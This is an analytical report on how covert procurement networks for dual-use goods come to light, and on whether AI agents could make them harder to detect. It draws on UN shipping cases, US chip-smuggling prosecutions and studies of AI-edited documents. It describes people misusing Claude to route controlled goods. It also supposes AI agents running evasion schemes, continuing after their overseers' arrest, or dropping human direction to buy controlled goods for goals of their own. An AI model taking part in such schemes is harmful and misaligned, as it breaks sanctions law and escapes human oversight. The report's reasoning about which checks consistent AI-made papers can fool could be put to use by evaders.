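# Does the detection of covert procurement depend on human error, greed and defection?

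## How covert procurement works and how it comes to light

Covert procurement means buying controlled goods for someone who may not lawfully have them. The goods are often ordinary industrial equipment, such as machine tools, vacuum pumps or high-voltage switches. Governments control them because they are dual-use, meaning that both car factories and weapons programmes can use them. Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea have all bought goods abroad this way, each through a procurement network, a group of people, companies and accounts that obtains goods for a hidden buyer.

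Many of the publicly known covert procurement networks came to light because someone in them filled in a form badly, took money that left a trail, or changed sides. Much of those people's work was correspondence and paperwork, and AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as email, accounts and software) could do a good deal of it. Whether investigators would still find a network that used AI agents this way depends on what traces a covert purchase leaves and whose files they are in.

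### One purchase from start to finish

Suppose a state workshop that makes missile parts in a country under embargo wants a five-axis machine tool, a computer-controlled cutter that can shape complicated metal parts. Car makers buy these machines, but the machines can also make parts for the centrifuges that enrich uranium, as Russell and Boureston note in *Illicit Trafficking Challenges* (2012). No reputable manufacturer will knowingly sell one to the workshop.

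The workshop gives a specification and a budget to a procurement agent, who buys on its behalf. One such agent in the 1980s was the commercial attaché at Iraq's embassy in Bonn, who, according to Russell and Boureston, found German companies that could fill Iraqi orders and arranged visits for Iraqi delegations. This step produces an internal order, which hardly anyone outside the buyer's government sees.

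The agent now needs a respectable customer to stand in for the workshop. He uses a front company, whose real or apparent business hides the true buyer. The one in our example trades in machine parts in a third country that is under no embargo. (A shell company exists on the register but has no real business.) The front company's director may be a nominee, someone who lends their name on another person's behalf, while the records omit the beneficial owner, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls the company. Registration creates a file with names, shareholdings and an address. The registry holds it, the firm that handled the paperwork usually keeps a copy, and in many countries anyone can look it up.

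Next the front company writes to a machine-tool maker, for example in Germany. Export controls require sellers to obtain a government licence before certain goods, software or technical knowledge leave the country. Official lists specify what is controlled, mostly by technical performance, and the licensing office considers who is buying and why. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, obliges all states to maintain such controls, though some do so far better than others.

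To judge the sale, the maker and the licensing office need to know who will finally use the machine, known as the end user. The customer signs an end-user statement, which names the user, the place and the purpose, and often includes a promise not to pass the goods on. This statement can be false. Our front company states that it will cut gearbox housings in its own workshop. This is its cover story, the false account of buyer, purpose and destination that a network gives to sellers, banks and officials. Russell and Boureston write that a group that bought for Pakistan between 2005 and 2010 had equipment sent to a home in Maryland so that its own company would look like the end user. The maker keeps the emails, the quotation and the order, and the licensing office keeps the application with the statement attached.

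Sanctions matter most at the next step, payment. They forbid dealings with named people and companies, or with whole countries, and they can apply even where the goods need no licence. According to The Legal 500's *Artificial Intelligence And OFAC Sanctions* (2026), US sanctions rules are generally neutral about technology, so they still forbid a prohibited deal when an AI agent starts the payment.

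The bank compares the names on the payment with the sanctions lists, and the front company is on none of them. The bank also holds an account file with identity papers and a declared beneficial owner, plus a payment message that gives the payer, payee and amount, but these records can reveal little about the deal. The Legal 500's *When Sanctions Evasion Becomes An AML Problem* (2026) describes the US Treasury's allegations about A7, a payment network that the Treasury links to Russia and placed under sanctions on 1 October 2026. The Treasury alleges that A7 puts forward a sub-agent as the contracting or paying party. The bank's documents then show one company paying another and omit the customer who benefits.

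A freight forwarder, a firm that arranges transport for others, books the crate onto a ship or an aircraft. The booking produces a packing list and a bill of lading (for air freight, an air waybill), which give the sender, the receiver, the weight and a description of the contents. The forwarder, the carrier and often the insurer see these documents, but none of these firms needs to know what it is part of. The Small Arms Survey, a research project, pooled 11 reports by UN investigators of North Korean sanctions-breaking and found that the country relied on unwitting banks and logistics companies. Individuals can also be unwitting participants, who serve the network without knowing what it is doing, or witting ones, who know.

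At the border, the exporter files a customs declaration stating the type, value and destination of the goods and whether they need a licence. Some exporters lie on this declaration. In 2004, according to Russell and Boureston, four employees of the Japanese company Horkos tried to send five-axis machines towards North Korea through South Korea, declaring that the machines needed no licence. Investigators believed that employees had sent more than 1,000 such machines to 16 countries on false papers.

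The crate arrives in the third country, where customs records an import. The front company signs for it and hands it to another forwarder for the last leg, perhaps with new papers and a new description. A few weeks later the machine is in the missile workshop. It still has its serial number, and it will eventually need spare parts.

By then the network has produced many false documents, but it does not hold all the copies. The maker, the bank, the forwarder, the registry and two customs services each have an independent record of the transaction, meaning one that someone outside the network makes and keeps. The hidden buyer's name appears in none of these records, and none of these outsiders sees the whole purchase.

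### How networks come to light

Covert procurement comes to light most simply when somebody notices a faulty document. The weight on the waybill may not match the machine on the invoice, or the end-user statement may give an address where no workshop could fit. Investigators also use link analysis, in which they compare registry files for shared details. A common telephone number or director can lead them from one company to another that claims to be unrelated.

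Payments leave their own trail, from their source to the people who spend the commissions and bribes. Insiders can also talk. An informant is a participant who secretly gives information to the authorities, as reportedly happened inside the nuclear supply network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing, whether or not they took part in it.

Sellers are another source of tips, if they are willing to report. Daniel Salisbury's *Shopping for Mass Destruction* (2024), published by the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, describes North Korea obtaining technology from willing exporters, from naive businesses and by duping firms that were trying to comply. Willing exporters will report nothing. The others might, but a suspicious seller has to turn down an order to be of use. *Preventing Illegal Exports* (2002), from the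 Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, says that a competitor may then take the sale, and that corporate vigilance is often short-lived.

Finally, physical inspection can uncover covert procurement. Customs officers may inspect an outgoing shipment, and inspectors may find a machine where it should not be.

These routes depend on human weakness to very different degrees. A member who betrays the network is disloyal, and one who reuses a telephone number is careless. But an officer who opens a crate labelled as farm equipment and finds a five-axis machine has uncovered a deliberate deception that the network carried out as well as it could.

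### The networks nobody caught

In January 2012 the US Department of Justice reported more than 250 cases over five years in which people had conspired to procure high-technology goods for foreign military programmes. Russell and Boureston, who cite the figure, add that these are only the known cases and others must have succeeded.

We cannot infer from the figure of 250 how many other schemes went undetected. If American investigators caught nine schemes in ten, about 28 got away. If they caught one in twenty, 4,750 did. The published record would look the same either way. It includes only networks that were caught, and this selection problem makes it a good guide to how networks fail but a very poor one to how often they do.

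Studying only exposed networks also makes it hard to tell what led to their exposure. If 60 out of a hypothetical 100 exposed networks had made a mistake in their paperwork, that would not show that mistakes led to detection, because undetected networks may make just as many on forms that nobody reads closely. Measuring how much a mistake raises the risk of detection would require counting mistakes among undetected networks as well. Court papers can also mislead, since a prosecutor has to prove the offence but need not reveal the first tip. A case that appears to have been uncovered by checking forms may have begun with an informant.

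Iraq is the one partial exception. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council forced it to give up its nuclear weapons programme, and a team from the International Atomic Energy Agency spent several years establishing what Iraq had bought and how. The team obtained Iraq's own account and checked it systematically against supplier, commercial and intelligence records from other countries. The Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS) calls Iraq the only country whose secret nuclear buying the public can understand in detail.

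The Iraqi files therefore include purchases that succeeded. Russell and Boureston report that in 1987 an Iraqi front company secretly bought half of a German firm, H & H Metalform, which supplied Iraq with flow-forming machines and missile parts. A few years later, a former employee of a centrifuge contractor made 20 complete centrifuge rotors and shipped them to Iraq through Austria. ISIS concludes from the wider record that states have been "remarkably adept" at getting round export controls, and that Western governments closed particular loopholes only after major scandals. The Iraqi cases come from one country in the 1980s, when far fewer records were searchable by computer, and detection may well have improved since. Still, Iraq is a rare case in which outsiders could see the successful purchases, and there were many of them.

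### Arnold's argument

Aaron Arnold investigated North Korean sanctions-breaking for the UN from 2019 to 2021. In *Algorithms of Evasion*, a RUSI paper published in May, Arnold (2026) argues that AI could undo two things that detection now relies on.

Human error is one weakness of these networks, and Arnold calls it "a common way of getting caught". A shell company needs forms, renewals and plausible contact details, and the few people behind a network can keep track of only so many sets. Registration mistakes involving the tanker *Koti*, for example, led UN investigators to evasion networks they had not known about. Generative AI could produce consistent papers for any number of companies, each with its own address and history. Arnold's earlier RUSI commentary, *Beware the Robots* (2025), cited Ocean Maritime Management, a North Korean shipping network with dozens of shell companies, and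 suggested that AI systems could feasibly create hundreds or thousands of such networks.

Arnold also worries that removing key people could be less effective against networks that use AI agents. Investigators have spent about two decades learning to identify and remove the person a network depends on. This works because members of criminal organisations have to trust each other and a good fixer is hard to replace. In a drug-trafficking network, Arnold says, filling the gap might take months. An AI agent is running software, so its owner can start another copy at once. The network might even carry on with prepared contingency plans after the people overseeing it are arrested.

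Both mechanisms are plausible, but it is harder to say how much they matter, because the evidence that errors often expose networks comes from networks that were caught. Arnold also describes investigators using more than errors to trace beneficial owners. They look for mistakes in how someone set up a structure, for common links such as a shared address or service provider, and for familiar patterns in how complex ownership chains are built. A network could fit a familiar pattern without having made a mistake.

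Arnold distinguishes AI-assisted from AI-enabled evasion. In AI-assisted evasion, people run the scheme and use AI for separate tasks, such as forging a bank statement. In AI-enabled evasion, AI models act autonomously over the entire scheme. Elsewhere in the paper, he defines AI-enabled evasion more loosely as the strategic use of AI for automation and scale, which might include a person who uses a text generator to forge many documents. The stricter definition is more useful because it depends on whether people or AI models run the scheme.

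His method is better suited to warning about a risk than to measuring it. He did the research between June and November 2025, with funding from the US State Department, and relied mainly on semi-structured interviews with AI experts, informal discussions with officials and others, official reports and existing literature. He ran no experiment and counted no cases, and he says his predictions assume that AI adoption will keep rising. His claim is stronger in the executive summary, where emerging networks of agents "can manage" complex schemes without direct human intervention, than in the later chapter, where they "could potentially" do so. He also writes in that chapter that AI has so far largely augmented existing tactics.

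International bodies had little more evidence. In *Complex Proliferation Financing and Sanctions Evasion Schemes* (2025), the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the global standards against money laundering, acknowledged a growing risk from AI but found the evidence "too nascent to draw conclusions" (quoted in Arnold).

He also concedes that AI is not necessarily changing the methods of evasion so much as making them faster and more effective, and that evaders will still need third-party intermediaries, secrecy jurisdictions and opaque financial structures. This limits his whole argument, because every intermediary involves at least one person. Each is therefore a human touchpoint, a step at which the network must use or deal with someone who can make a mistake or talk, even if a machine wrote the correspondence.

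### People with tools, people with agents, agents alone

"AI-enabled" can cover situations that leave investigators with very different openings, so it helps to sort them by who is in charge.

The most familiar case is a person using an AI tool. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, published an example in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* in September 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Weapons, spying and cyber operations*, Anthropic alleges that a procurement manager in Russia used Claude to find intermediaries in China and Hong Kong for European-made goods, and to work out routes through third countries that could hide the destination. The goods included German-made magnetometers, which measure magnetic fields. No court has tested the claim, and the newspaper mentions no completed purchase.

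If the allegation is right, it supports Arnold's concession. In 2009 Japanese police arrested officials of a trading firm over an attempt to export a magnetometer to Myanmar, on an order that Russell and Boureston trace to a front company in Hong Kong. The item and the city were much the same in the alleged case seventeen years later, but that case also involved an AI assistant, so one more outsider, the AI company, held a record.

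A second possibility is a network in which people set the goal and supply the money, while AI agents write to sellers, manage the companies and keep the paperwork consistent. This is AI-enabled evasion in Arnold's strict sense. It is also one form of an AI-run network, meaning a procurement network in which AI agents handle the planning, correspondence and records, with or without human direction. As of autumn 2026, no case in procurement is publicly known. One might be in a sealed indictment or an obscure court file, and because of the selection problem, the lack of known cases is weak evidence that none exist.

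The nearest parallel is in hacking. Anthropic said that criminals and state-backed hackers were using groups of agents to carry out large parts of cyberattacks, often with humans as overseers (The Business Times, *Anthropic blocks Russian hackers, Chinese AI labs accused of misusing Claude*, 2026). That makes a directed procurement network more plausible. But hacking can be done entirely on computers, whereas procuring a machine tool means moving several tonnes of equipment out of a factory and across a border.

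The network Arnold describes, which keeps operating after its overseers are arrested, belongs here too because it still pursues the goal that people gave it. It would still be awkward to investigate, because the suspects in custody may not know what their agents did next.

The remaining possibility is that an organisation's AI agents stop following human direction and obtain controlled goods for goals that no person set. There might then be nobody behind the purchases to arrest or persuade to testify, though the seller, the bank and the forwarder would still have their records. No case of this kind is publicly known either, and Arnold does not describe one, because the agents in his scenarios get their objectives from human operators.

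## Mistakes in documents and cover stories

Bank compliance officers, licensing officials, customs officers and UN investigators have to decide whether to believe trade documents. Four signs can help them find a false one: a forged feature, details that contradict each other, details that contradict an independent record, and customer behavior that does not fit the customer's claimed business.

### How an examiner finds a false document

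North Korean shipping provides examples of forged features. In the summer of 2017 the *Xin Guang Hai*, a cargo ship that carried North Korean coal, transmitted a false IMO number. An IMO number is a unique seven-digit code that identifies a vessel, according to OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office. The false number that United Nations (2018) investigators recorded in report S/2018/171 had eight digits, so anyone who knew the format could have spotted it. The North Korean tanker *Chon Ma San* was better disguised. Someone had painted the 3s in its number into 8s, which kept it the right length, so an inspector would have had to examine the paint closely or look the number up.

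Contradictions between details take more reading to find. The coal on the *Bai Mei 8* supposedly came from Nakhodka, a Russian port, but according to the ship's crew list, the crew had joined in Nampo, North Korea.

Other false papers can be exposed only by comparing them with outside evidence. According to its documents, the *Kai Xiang* loaded at Nakhodka on 31 August 2017, but a satellite image from that day shows it loading in Nampo. The UN investigators found that many such papers came with authentic stamps and verification documents even though the ships had never visited the ports in question, so examining the stamps would not have revealed the fraud.

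Finally, an examiner can look at what the customer does rather than at the papers. The bill of lading for the tanker *Lighthouse Winmore* listed Taichung, Taiwan, as the destination. But the company that chartered the ship obtained three large fenders, which keep two hulls apart when ships lie side by side, and the UN investigators took this as evidence that the company planned to transfer oil at sea. A similar mismatch appears in a November 2025 indictment, reported in Fox Business' *2 Americans, 2 Chinese nationals accused of illegally exporting Nvidia GPUs*. Prosecutors allege that a Florida front company called Janford Realtor never did any real estate business and bought advanced AI chips for China.

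A more careful network would have avoided the mistakes with the extra digit and the crew list, but the *Kai Xiang* would still not have been in Nakhodka on 31 August.

### The tanker *Koti*

Arnold uses the *Koti*, a Panamanian-flagged tanker, as his example of a network caught through bad paperwork. But the UN report he cites, S/2018/171, gives a different account of both the registration errors and where they led.

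The *Koti* met a North Korean tanker at sea on 9 December 2017 and probably transferred oil to it, according to the sanctions database OpenSanctions. Around that time, the *Koti* was turning on and off its Automatic Identification System, the transmitter that reports a ship's position. NK News, a news site that covers North Korea, reported that South Korean officials decided on 21 December not to let the ship leave port. So the United Nations investigators were examining the paperwork of a ship that South Korea was already holding.

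The owner of the *Koti*, registered in Panama, had leased the ship to a company registered in Samoa. That company claimed to have leased it to a third, Sailing Petrochemical, just before the transfer at sea. The register listed a fourth company, Harmonized Resources Shipping Management, as the ship's operator. It was registered in Hong Kong and based in the Chinese port of Dalian.

The owner told the investigators that the entry for Harmonized Resources was an error, and "corrected" it by registering itself as the operator. But correspondence showed that Harmonized Resources had obtained the IMO company numbers for both the owner and the firm that managed the ship's safety. A company listed by mistake is unlikely to have done that, so the original entry was probably accurate.

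The entry was useful because it led to Lu Tiehe, the contact for Harmonized Resources. The investigators connected him with an earlier case involving a ship called the *Light* and described him as an associate of Fan Mintian, whom they linked to both the *Light* and another intercepted ship, the *Jie Shun*. Lu denied having any contact with Fan. The investigators cited their own reports from 2014 and 2017 on these connections, so they already knew about the people the entry led them to. Arnold, who later joined the UN panel, may know more about the case than the report contains, but the published account of the *Koti* is poor evidence that clerical errors expose unknown networks.

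The *Koti* case is better evidence for the value of records that a network cannot rewrite. The owner could change the operator's name on the register, but it could not change the earlier correspondence. Port inspectors also had their own data, which, according to UPI (2018), linked the ship to a Chinese company, apparently one in Dalian. An AI agent that kept the owner's papers in perfect order would have had no control over the inspectors' files.

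But outside records have gaps. Sayari's *Understanding DPRK Ship-to-Ship Transfers Using Public Records* traces Sailing Petrochemical to a ship manager that UN investigators had named in other cases. Sayari, which sells corporate data, nevertheless concluded that public records alone could not establish who was responsible for the *Koti* during the transfer, because the registries in Liberia and the Marshall Islands disclose so little.

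### The order for 750 servers

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China through Thailand. The law presumes all three men innocent. The allegations below come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, which summarises the criminal complaints.

In October 2023, English allegedly ordered 750 computer servers for about $170 million from a Californian hardware company, supposedly on behalf of a company in Thailand. Six hundred of them contained a chip that needed a licence for export to China. English signed a certificate that the servers were not going to China, and in January 2024 he transferred over $20 million in part payment.

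That month, with a compliance review coming up, he asked the seller to add Zheng and Kelly to the email thread. The seller replied that Zheng's company was in China, and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was copied in. In early February the chip maker tried and failed to verify the end user in Thailand. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, which draws on the charging document, adds that employees of the chip maker voiced suspicions, after which the seller put the order on hold and refunded the money. In April English allegedly tried to buy 500 servers for a second Thai company, with a new end-user statement, but that order also failed.

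Forgery detection would not have helped, because English signed the certificate himself and its contents were allegedly untrue. The seller noticed conduct that did not fit the claimed business, since a company spending $170 million would normally want one of its own people in the conversation. Zheng's company was also an unlikely participant because, according to CRN, it supposedly sold fitness electronics.

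An AI agent could quite easily have prevented the seller's remark by writing as an employee of the Thai company and answering every question within minutes. AI would also have saved work on the company's image. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Kelly wrote in June 2023 that "they" needed details of the company's customers and revenue, and compared the company with a competitor that had a good website and company presentations. English replied, "I'm not breaking my back. I fake these weeks ago."

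The chip maker's check is harder to judge because the Justice Department does not specify what the company's staff tried. If they only wanted more paperwork, AI could have produced it, but it would have been much less use if they telephoned a landlord or looked for a data centre. The case therefore does not show whether better documents would have satisfied them.

It is also unclear how the investigation began. CRN reports that in early 2024 the US Commerce Department received an anonymous email tip about English's company, with screenshots of emails between English and Zheng. The two companies' doubts stopped the sale, but investigators may have learned of it from whoever sent the tip.

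Nvidia, which CRN identifies as the likely chip maker, said the complaint shows that its checks work well. The checks did work on these two orders, but a failed check would be less visible, at least for a while. In a separate case, prosecutors say a scheme to supply China involved about $2.5 billion worth of servers. One defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026.

### Two kinds of consistency

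A cover story can be internally consistent, with the same address, director and purpose on every form. It can also be consistent with records that the network does not control.

A front company might claim to cut gearbox housings on its new machine tool. An AI agent can easily make the company's papers consistent with each other by checking every letter against a list of invented facts.

It is harder to make a cover story agree with outside records. If a company says it machines gearbox housings, there should be a building at its address with enough electricity for a machine shop, and customers who have received the housings and recorded the payments in their accounts. An AI agent can write an invoice, but the invoice will not appear in the customer's books unless the customer exists and cooperates.

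Some independent records are much easier to match than this, because the people who keep them know only what the network has told them. A company registry may file whatever name a director declares, and a forwarder may copy the sender's description of the goods. An examiner who compares an end-user statement with such a record will find that they agree, because the same network supplied the information in both. The stamps on the North Korean coal papers were authentic but gave false assurance for the same reason. Even a ship's reported position depends on a transmitter on board. The UN investigators describe how the *Cheng Hong* loaded coal in Nampo, waited near the Chinese port of Penglai and then transmitted a false change in its draft, the depth at which it sat in the water, to suggest it had loaded there.

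An examiner needs to ask how the keeper of a record got the information in it. A satellite photographs a ship and a bank receives money, but a registry may only have received a form. It is much harder for AI to make a cover story match the photograph than the form.

People can sometimes stage what an outsider sees. According to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, the indictment in Sun's case describes him helping to set up "dummy" servers for a US government inspection in December 2025, after the real ones had gone to China. Software could have written the inventory, but the deception also needed a building, convincing hardware and someone to meet the inspector.

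### How well AI-made documents hold up

Arnold argues that mass-produced forgeries threaten any system that relies on documents, because banks and officials often cannot inspect the goods or check with the supposed issuer. He cites a 2024 alert in which FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial intelligence unit, described a rise in banks' reports of suspected deepfakes, often involving false identity documents. This is good evidence that criminals use deepfakes, but not of how often they succeed, because the banks reported only the cases they suspected.

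Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, tested publicly available image models, including Stable Diffusion, Qwen and Flux. The models could reproduce the general look of an identity document but not its structural and forensic authenticity. Vinogradov suggests that people may overestimate the risk of forgeries good enough to pass a forensic examination.

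Governments design identity documents to resist copying. Bank statements are easier to forge, especially if the forger starts with a real one. Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, took 47 genuine financial documents that belonged to one of the team. AI agents used an editing tool to turn these into 134 forged files, replacing his identity with those of three invented loan applicants but keeping the layout, fonts, amounts and dates. Three people with experience of checking loan applications each reviewed one applicant's package, without knowing it had been altered.

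Reviewers judged 132 files and marked 115 of them as clear. They raised a concern caused by an actual edit in only 14 cases, about 11%, and all 14 involved account or taxpayer numbers that did not match. No reviewer identified an edit from the way it looked. Some complained that the backgrounds of savings statements looked inconsistent, but the genuine statements had the same shading.

The editing process had accidentally introduced the mismatched numbers, and the researchers knowingly left them in. AI agents also make clerical errors. When the numbers disagreed within one file, the reviewers noticed in 9 of 23 cases. When they had to compare two files to see the mismatch, they noticed in 5 of 78. They raised no valid concerns in the 31 files without a mismatch.

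This study is small, and its figures are rough. The three reviewers earned $25 or $30 each and may have worked less carefully than they would with a lender's money at stake. The same false number could appear in many files, so the 132 judgements are not independent tests. The packages contained no genuine files, so the study cannot measure false alarms. Most of the 31 files without a mismatch were credit card statements, so document type may partly explain that result. The team also has a commercial interest, because it includes employees of Scam.ai, which develops tools for detecting forged documents. Ren and colleagues did not test a fully consistent package, and they point out that reviewers might have found other evidence or contacted the issuer.

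Still, the pattern fits the shipping cases. Examining a page closely achieved little, but comparing details worked when people did it. They most often missed mismatches between files, which software should be good at finding. Software would also flag some honest applicants, such as those who have several accounts or have moved house.

Software for recognising AI-made images also has difficulty with documents. Developers have mostly tested it on photographs. In *Beyond Natural Images*, Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested existing detectors on AI-generated documents and found that their average AUC fell by more than 7%. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a random fake a more suspicious score than a random genuine item, so 50% is no better than guessing. Training the detectors on documents closed part of the gap.

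Even a perfect detector of this kind would have limited value against covert procurement, because a network does not need to forge most of its papers. A front company can issue its own invoices and its director can sign an end-user statement, so the documents are genuine even when their contents are false. Honest companies may also use AI to write their letters, so evidence that AI produced a document would prove little.

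North Korea's remote IT workers have used both kinds of consistency. According to Arnold, they have used generative AI to create online personas, CVs and cover letters for jobs with foreign companies. They also had help from a US citizen, who went to prison for making them appear to be in the United States. The workers in that scheme got jobs at 309 American companies. Arnold does not claim that the scheme used AI, but an apparent US presence is the sort of outside detail that a network may still want a person to provide.

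### How many mistakes it takes

Some simple arithmetic can show how much a fall in the error rate might matter. Suppose a network produces *k* documents, each of which has a probability *e* of containing a mistake. Examiners notice a share *d* of the mistakes. The chance that a given document leads to exposure is then *ed*, the chance that it does not is 1 − *ed*, and the chance that at least one of the *k* documents exposes the network is

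1 − (1 − *ed*)^*k*

The values below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real procurement network.

| Documents (*k*) | Error rate (*e*) | Share noticed (*d*) | Chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2% | 30% | about 70% |
| 200 | 0.2% | 30% | about 11% |
| 2,000 | 0.2% | 30% | about 70% |
| 200 | 2% | 6.4% | about 23% |
| 200 | 0.2% | 100% | about 33% |

If AI reduces the error rate from 2% to 0.2%, the network's chance of exposure drops from about 70% to about 11%. If the network then uses AI to produce ten times as many documents, the chance returns to about 70%. Arnold expects AI to bring both accuracy and scale, which have opposite effects on the risk of exposure. A network that wanted to stay hidden could use AI to reduce errors without expanding.

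The 6.4% in the table is the rate at which the loan reviewers noticed mismatches between files. At that rate, even a careless network would probably get through. The last row shows the most that examiners could gain by getting better at spotting mistakes. If they noticed every one, a network with 200 documents and an error rate of 0.2% would still escape about two times in three, because its documents would usually contain no mistakes.

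All of this assumes that mistakes are independent of each other, and that noticing one does not depend on noticing another. The first assumption is doubtful in an AI-run network. Suppose an agent fills in all 200 documents from a single list of facts, and there is a 2% chance that the list contains an error. If it does, all 200 documents are wrong and somebody is almost certain to notice. Otherwise, none of them contains a mistake. The chance of exposure is therefore about 2%, instead of 70% if the mistakes were independent. The average number of noticed mistakes is 1.2 either way, but with a shared list they nearly all occur together.

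Examiners can also share weaknesses. Suppose they all use the same software, and there is a 30% chance that it can recognise a certain type of mistake. If it cannot, producing more documents with that mistake adds no risk. The chance of exposure through that type of mistake therefore never rises above 30%, no matter how many documents contain it, so greater scale would not necessarily bring the risk back.

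The formula also leaves out the central falsehood of the cover story. If there is no machine shop at the address, every document that mentions the shop is false, even if the error rate is zero. However carefully an agent types, the chance of discovery then depends on how often someone compares the claim with a record the network did not supply.

Finally, the formula treats one noticed mistake as the end of the whole network, though the network may lose only an order. Suppose the 2,000 documents belong to ten front companies with 200 each. Each company has about an 11% chance of exposure, and there is about a 70% chance that at least one is caught. On average the network loses roughly one company in ten, a loss it might tolerate unless investigators can trace the other nine through that company.

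## Addresses, people and accounts used more than once

Investigators who catch one front company can look for others in its network by checking which companies share details with it, such as a director or a bank account. This method, called link analysis, can find even companies with flawless documents, because it works on true details as well as false ones.

### From one company to a cluster

Investigators first collect details. Besides company registries, they can use shipping databases, which list each vessel's owner and manager, and website records, which often name whoever registered the site. Bank records can reveal more, but investigators usually need a government's help to get them.

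*In China's Shadow* (2016), by the Washington research group C4ADS, is an unusually clear example of the method. The researchers began with 39 ships that UN investigators or NK News had connected with North Korea. They looked up the companies that owned and managed the ships, then those companies' directors and shareholders, then the other companies and ships those people ran. They ended up with 147 ships, 167 people and 248 companies. Only four of the original ships had any beneficial owner on file, so the researchers had to identify the people through the registries.

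Next, investigators have to decide which entries refer to the same person or address. C4ADS found two company owners surnamed Sun whose home addresses had the same flat number in the same lane, spelled differently. A search for identical text would have missed the match, but a looser search might mistake neighbours for members of the same household. Names are even harder to match. C4ADS found a ceramics firm whose owner had the same name as the head of a trading group, and said it would need to investigate further to know whether they were the same person. United Nations investigators had better evidence about Kim Song Il, the North Korean director of a Hong Kong company, whose signature on a plea bargain in the United States was identical to the one in the company's registration papers.

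Investigators can then link companies that share a detail. A brochure for Saeng Pil Trading Corporation gave the same address, telephone number and fax number as a letter from the president of Green Pine, a North Korean arms company under UN sanctions. UN investigators concluded that Saeng Pil was Green Pine under another name. They also examined a contract for Scud missile parts that named an Egyptian buyer missing from Egypt's company register. The buyer's address and fax numbers matched those of a real company, Arab International Optronics. Egypt denied that this company was involved and replied, correctly, that similar names do not make two companies identical, but this does not explain the matching fax numbers.

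Some shared details mean very little, and investigators need to discard them. Every Hong Kong company must have a company secretary, and many hire a specialised firm for the job. Of the Hong Kong companies for which C4ADS had the data, 76% gave their secretary's address as their own. Six secretarial firms represented 82 of the 160 Hong Kong companies on the list. A secretarial firm can have many honest clients, so to judge whether this concentration is suspicious, we would need to know what share of all Hong Kong companies the six represent. The method also exaggerates the concentration, because C4ADS built its list by following directors from one company to another, and a director with several companies will probably hire the same secretary for all of them.

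One match is rarely enough. Suppose a registry lists a million companies, spread evenly over 100,000 addresses. Any suspect company will then share its address with about ten others by chance. If investigators also require a match on a second detail, with 1,000 equally common values, they should expect only 0.01 chance matches. This calculation holds only if the two details are independent. Companies that use the same secretarial firm share both its address and its telephone number, so a match on both is hardly more suspicious than a match on the address alone.

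Investigators still have to examine the remaining cluster of companies using evidence such as customs records, payments or a visit. C4ADS warned that being named in its report did not imply that a company had broken any law. Much of North Korea's trade was legal at the time, and the researchers often had no financial data on individual transactions.

### The Hongxiang companies

One of the 39 ships was the *Pole Star*. The shipping database listed its owner as Hong Xiang 66 (HK) Shipping. Hong Kong's registry had no company with exactly that name, but it had Hong Xiang 66 (Hong Kong) Shipping, whose sole owner was Ma Xiaohong, a Chinese businesswoman. She chaired the Liaoning Hongxiang Group, a trading conglomerate with offices in Dandong, on the North Korean border.

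The chairwoman's name, entered correctly on a form, led C4ADS to the group. Hong Kong required shareholders and directors to supply copies of their passports, which made a false name harder to use. The group was also open about its main business. Its website described it as a "bridge between the DPRK [North Korea] and the world".

According to customs data, the group's largest company, Dandong Hongxiang Industrial Development, did about $532 million of business with North Korea between January 2011 and September 2015. Its exports included two shipments of aluminium oxide, which has ordinary industrial uses but can also protect parts of uranium centrifuges from corrosion. C4ADS could not identify the end user.

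Heavy trade with North Korea did not in itself violate sanctions, and the case against Dandong Hongxiang also relied on financial evidence. According to a New Jersey court document cited by the United Nations investigators, the sanctioned Korea Kwangson Banking Corporation financed or guaranteed the company's sales from December 2009 until at least September 2015. The US Treasury alleged that Dandong Hongxiang had used front companies to make transactions for the bank. Four of these fronts had the same address as DCB Finance, which made transfers for a different North Korean bank. An offshore address can belong to an agent who forms companies for hundreds of clients, so the shared address would be weak evidence by itself. Kwangson was also a major shareholder in another Hongxiang company, which is stronger evidence.

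It is unclear whether link analysis started the American case. Panjiva, which supplied C4ADS with customs data, notes that US sanctions on Dandong Hongxiang followed the C4ADS investigation. But the New Jersey filing that the UN investigators cite dates from 3 August 2016, before C4ADS published its report in September. C4ADS may have shared its findings earlier, or the government may already have had its own findings.

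### Glocom's radios

In July 2016 a UN member state intercepted an air shipment from China to Eritrea. UN investigators inspected 45 boxes and found military radio equipment, some of it labelled "Glocom". Somebody had stiffened the rucksacks in the shipment with packaging from North Korean cigarettes.

Glocom advertised itself as a Malaysian company, but it was not on the Malaysian register and had no presence at its listed address. Its website linked it to two real Malaysian companies. The site listed International Golden Services as the contact, and International Global Systems had registered the site. The investigators concluded that both companies were acting for Glocom.

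The investigators needed other evidence to connect Glocom to North Korea. An invoice to one of Glocom's suppliers carried the address of Pan Systems Pyongyang, and Glocom's company stamp included the letters "NKPY-PAN". The investigators already knew the name Pan Systems. 38 North's *A Familiar Story* (2017) points out that the company had appeared in the previous year's UN report and that South Korea had sanctioned it. Without that knowledge, the invoice would have led them to another unfamiliar company.

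Bank records strengthened the connection by showing that Ryang Su Nyo, the director of Pan Systems Pyongyang, had opened accounts at the same North Korean bank in the names of Pan Systems and International Global Systems. Pan Systems had also received money from KOMID, a North Korean arms dealer under UN sanctions. The UN investigators often cite only "information obtained by the Panel", so a foreign government or an insider may have supplied some of this. The Glocom case therefore shows what link analysis can add after a seizure, but it is weaker evidence that link analysis could have found the network on its own.

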